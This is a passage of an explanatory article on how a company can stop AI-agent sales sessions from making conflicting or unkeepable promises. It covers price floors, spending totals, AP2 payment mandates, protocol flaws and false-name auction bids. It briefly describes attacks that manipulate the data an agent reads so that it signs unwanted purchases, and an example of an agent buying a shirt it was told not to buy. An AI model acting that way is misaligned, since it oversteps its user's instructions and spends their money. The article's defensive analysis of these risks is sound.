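This check doesn't establish which price was wrong. If the load has a 35 percent chance of being late, the company took on an expected loss of $50 when it sold the first contract for $300. Refusing to sell the second for $650 leaves it with a gamble that has the same expected loss.

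The record is least effective at catching combinations of choices that are worse than another available combination. In the closed-port example, the shipper's other offer was no longer available by the time the agent dealt with the haulier. Neither of the haulier's two options was then better in both outcomes, so the software would not have flagged either one. It could catch the mistake only if both choices were still open and each session reported all its options, so that it could total and compare the four combinations.

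### What the other controls stop

A company can use several simpler controls with the record or instead of it.

| Control | Sure loss from conflicting prices | Choices worse than another available combination | Promises that can't all be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding offers | Allow time for a check | Allow time for a check | Allow time for a check |
| Expiry times | Give an adversary less time to collect quotes | Little effect | Free unsold stock, but don't prevent double booking |
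| Price limits outside the model | Prevent it if the limits are consistent | Little effect | No effect |
| Limit on total loss | Restricts its size | Little effect | Restricts the compensation owed |
| Human approval above a threshold | Prevents it if the reviewer sees the combined position | Prevents them if the reviewer sees all the open choices | Prevents them if the reviewer sees all the promises |

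Making offers non-binding doesn't help by itself, because if each session can confirm its own offers, five sessions can still confirm the same dock. Expiry times alone are also weak protection. A quote that lasts until five o'clock gives an adversary all afternoon to find a conflicting one, and even two minutes may be long enough for someone whose software opens twenty sessions at once.

Price limits can stop a sure loss without a record of past sales. Xu and Zhu's software blocks purchases above a cap, and a seller's software could similarly block sales below a floor. Floors of $250 for late-delivery cover and $600 for the opposite contract would be too low, because they would let through both the $300 and $650 quotes. Floors of $320 and $690 add up to $1,010, so no one could buy the pair for less than it pays out, whatever prices the model proposed. The company then only has to keep its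 floors consistent, which is much easier than doing the same for thousands of separate answers.

Human approval fails if the threshold applies to each deal separately. A manager who reviews only contracts priced above $1,000 would never see either late-delivery quote. The threshold has to apply to the running total for a load or sailing. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, warns that payments kept below a reporting threshold can each look plausible while the harm builds up.

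The survey also warns against relying on several AI agents to approve a large transaction, because one attack may work on all of them if they run on the same model. Generous spending limits permit large unauthorised payments, while strict ones block ordinary business.

Mao and colleagues recommend adding up exposure across transactions, as the freight company's record does. But their survey doesn't measure how well such limits work, and they think methods for detecting losses that build up over days or weeks are immature.

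### What agent-payment standards record

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases that AI agents make on someone's behalf. Google released the first version in 2025 and the second in April 2026. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, relies on signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate authorises a specific purchase, and a payment mandate records the payee, the amount and the card or account to charge. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed offer, which ties them to that purchase. The merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts. In a dispute, these documents are evidence of what the user and each company saw.

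A user who won't be present for the purchase can sign an open mandate that sets limits, such as a list of approved merchants, a maximum price and a total budget. The rules in AP2's *Payment Mandate* require whoever checks a payment to add it to the amount already spent under the mandate and refuse it if the total would exceed the budget. If five copies of the freight company's buying agent share a $700 budget and each agrees to hire a truck for $648, only the first payment should go through. However, the budget doesn't limit what the agents can agree to, so the other hauliers might still claim cancellation fees.

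The budget also depends on checking and recording each payment in a single, indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues list AP2's lack of such a step among the known problems. If two $648 payments arrive together, AP2 may check both while the agent's recorded spending is still zero, and both may pass.

Another rule forbids a shopping agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a rejection for its previous attempt. This rule applies to the agent, although the same specification treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. A company would be safer if the software that checks payments enforced the rule.

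Jiang and colleagues analysed AP2 and three other standards with Tamarin, a program that tests whether any sequence of steps allowed by a protocol breaks a stated requirement. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. In some cases, individually valid steps were invalid in combination, much like the freight agent's promises.

One of these flaws was in x402, a payment standard that Coinbase started. In a test on working software, a server accepted a signed voucher and delivered the service without first reserving the customer's money. The customer then withdrew it, so the payment failed. The researchers reproduced this in Coinbase's software, but extra checks in two other versions blocked it. Most of their findings concern models of the written rules, so they don't show that systems in commercial use have the same flaws.

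AP2 protects a company less when it promises too much as a seller. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant's signature on an order signals that the merchant will fulfil it. The specification makes the merchant responsible for its inventory and prices. Five sessions could therefore sign offers for the same dock, and five customers could pay with valid mandates. The two late-delivery contracts would also pass as correct purchases. The adversary would then hold signed evidence of everything the company had promised.

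A valid signature also doesn't prove that the user wanted the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) points out that AP2 doesn't protect the catalogue data and messages an agent reads before anyone signs, so an attacker who manipulates them can get a valid signature on an unwanted purchase. The paper identifies 48 threats and rates eight as high risk in at least one type of system. The researchers demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built because no complete public version of AP2 was available.

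Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The freight company's session logs have the same limitation.

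### One adversary posing as many customers

A company might limit its losses by capping each customer's cover at $2,000, but an adversary with twenty accounts could still buy $40,000. False accounts are easy to set up, and in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) consider it virtually impossible to identify every participant on the internet.

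They show how false names can also lower the price in an auction. Suppose the freight company auctions two dock slots (the figures here are theirs multiplied by 100). An adversary values each slot at $700, and another customer would pay $1,200 for the pair but nothing for one. The company uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part.

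If the adversary bids under one name, it wins both slots and pays $1,200, the value the other customer would otherwise have received. If it instead bids $700 for one slot under each of two names, it still wins both slots but pays less. Without the first name's bid, the other customer would win the pair, worth $1,200, so that bid reduces the other bidders' total value to the $700 from the second name's slot. The first name pays the $500 difference. The second name also pays $500, so the adversary pays $1,000 in total and saves $200.

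Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most and also make it best for everyone to bid honestly under one name.

To see why, suppose such an auction existed. Each of the adversary's two names would still win with any bid above $500, so the auction couldn't charge either name more than about $500. Otherwise, a bidder in that position could gain by bidding less. The auction would also have to sell both slots for about $1,000 to someone who bids $700 for each under one name, or that person would use two names instead.

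Suppose a bidder really values each slot at $550. The pair is worth $1,100 to this bidder and $1,200 to the other customer, so the other customer should win. But if the bidder claims to value each slot at $700, it gets both for about $1,000. The bidder gains about $100 by lying, so the auction can't have both properties.

The same auction rule is safe under some conditions, such as when the slots are interchangeable and no bidder values an additional slot more than the previous one. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that resists false names in general, but it doesn't always give the goods to the bidders who value them most.

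The freight company can avoid much of the problem by limiting its total sales for each dock, load and sailing. These limits work regardless of how many names an adversary uses. However, if reservations are free, an adversary with six accounts could hold the only dock for an hour by making one ten-minute reservation after another. A non-refundable $20 deposit per reservation would make this cost $120, but it would also drive away some honest customers.

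Reliable identity would help, but current standards only partly provide it. PayPal says AP2 relies for now on selected lists of trusted participants. Even a list can fail if the software mistakes one participant for another. Jiang and colleagues found that AP2's software could treat two different merchants as the same one if they had the same name, the same website and blank identification numbers.

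### What central control costs

The software check takes milliseconds, but a human approval may take hours. A reservation can also lose the company a sale, because customers in the other sessions may book elsewhere while session 1 holds the dock. If five customers each have an independent 40 percent chance of accepting and none will wait, reserving the dock for one cuts the chance of a sale from 92 percent to 40 percent. Non-binding offers to all five would avoid this, but some customers would accept and then learn that the dock was already booked.

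A shared record can also leak information between confidential negotiations. A shipper who asks for every slot on Friday can learn how busy the company is. Someone who sees the price of on-time cover rise from $650 to $700 may guess that another customer has just bought late-delivery cover. The software can withhold names and reasons from the sessions, but customers can still infer something from a refusal or a new price.

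Replacing customers' details with digital fingerprints may not keep them secret. According to Jiang and colleagues, a known problem with AP2 is that a predictable fingerprint can reveal the contents of an order. An outsider can calculate the fingerprint of each likely order and look for a match. If the freight company has 30 slots and 50 known customers, there are only 1,500 combinations to try.

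The record is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, the company has to either refuse every sale or let sessions make unchecked promises. Lan and colleagues chose to refuse any transaction that fails verification. They also assume nobody has compromised the checking program, so their results don't cover an attack on it.

A company with twenty docks could rely less on the record by giving each of four groups of sessions five docks to sell. Each group could keep selling when the record was unavailable, but one might run out while another still had docks left.

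Finally, a record of quantities doesn't show whether the terms of two sales conflict. Suppose a truck has room for twenty pallets. One session sells ten places to a chocolate maker and promises that nothing with a strong smell will travel on the same truck. Another session sells the other ten to a fish wholesaler. The pallets fit, so the software approves both sales.

An entry could include the chocolate maker's condition if it took the form used in research on commitment protocols. The software could then refuse the fish, but only if both sessions described their goods and conditions in terms it could compare. A language model would probably write those descriptions, and two sessions might use different words for the same restriction. The company could instead let sessions choose from a fixed list of conditions, such as "no strong odours", and send any other special request to staff.
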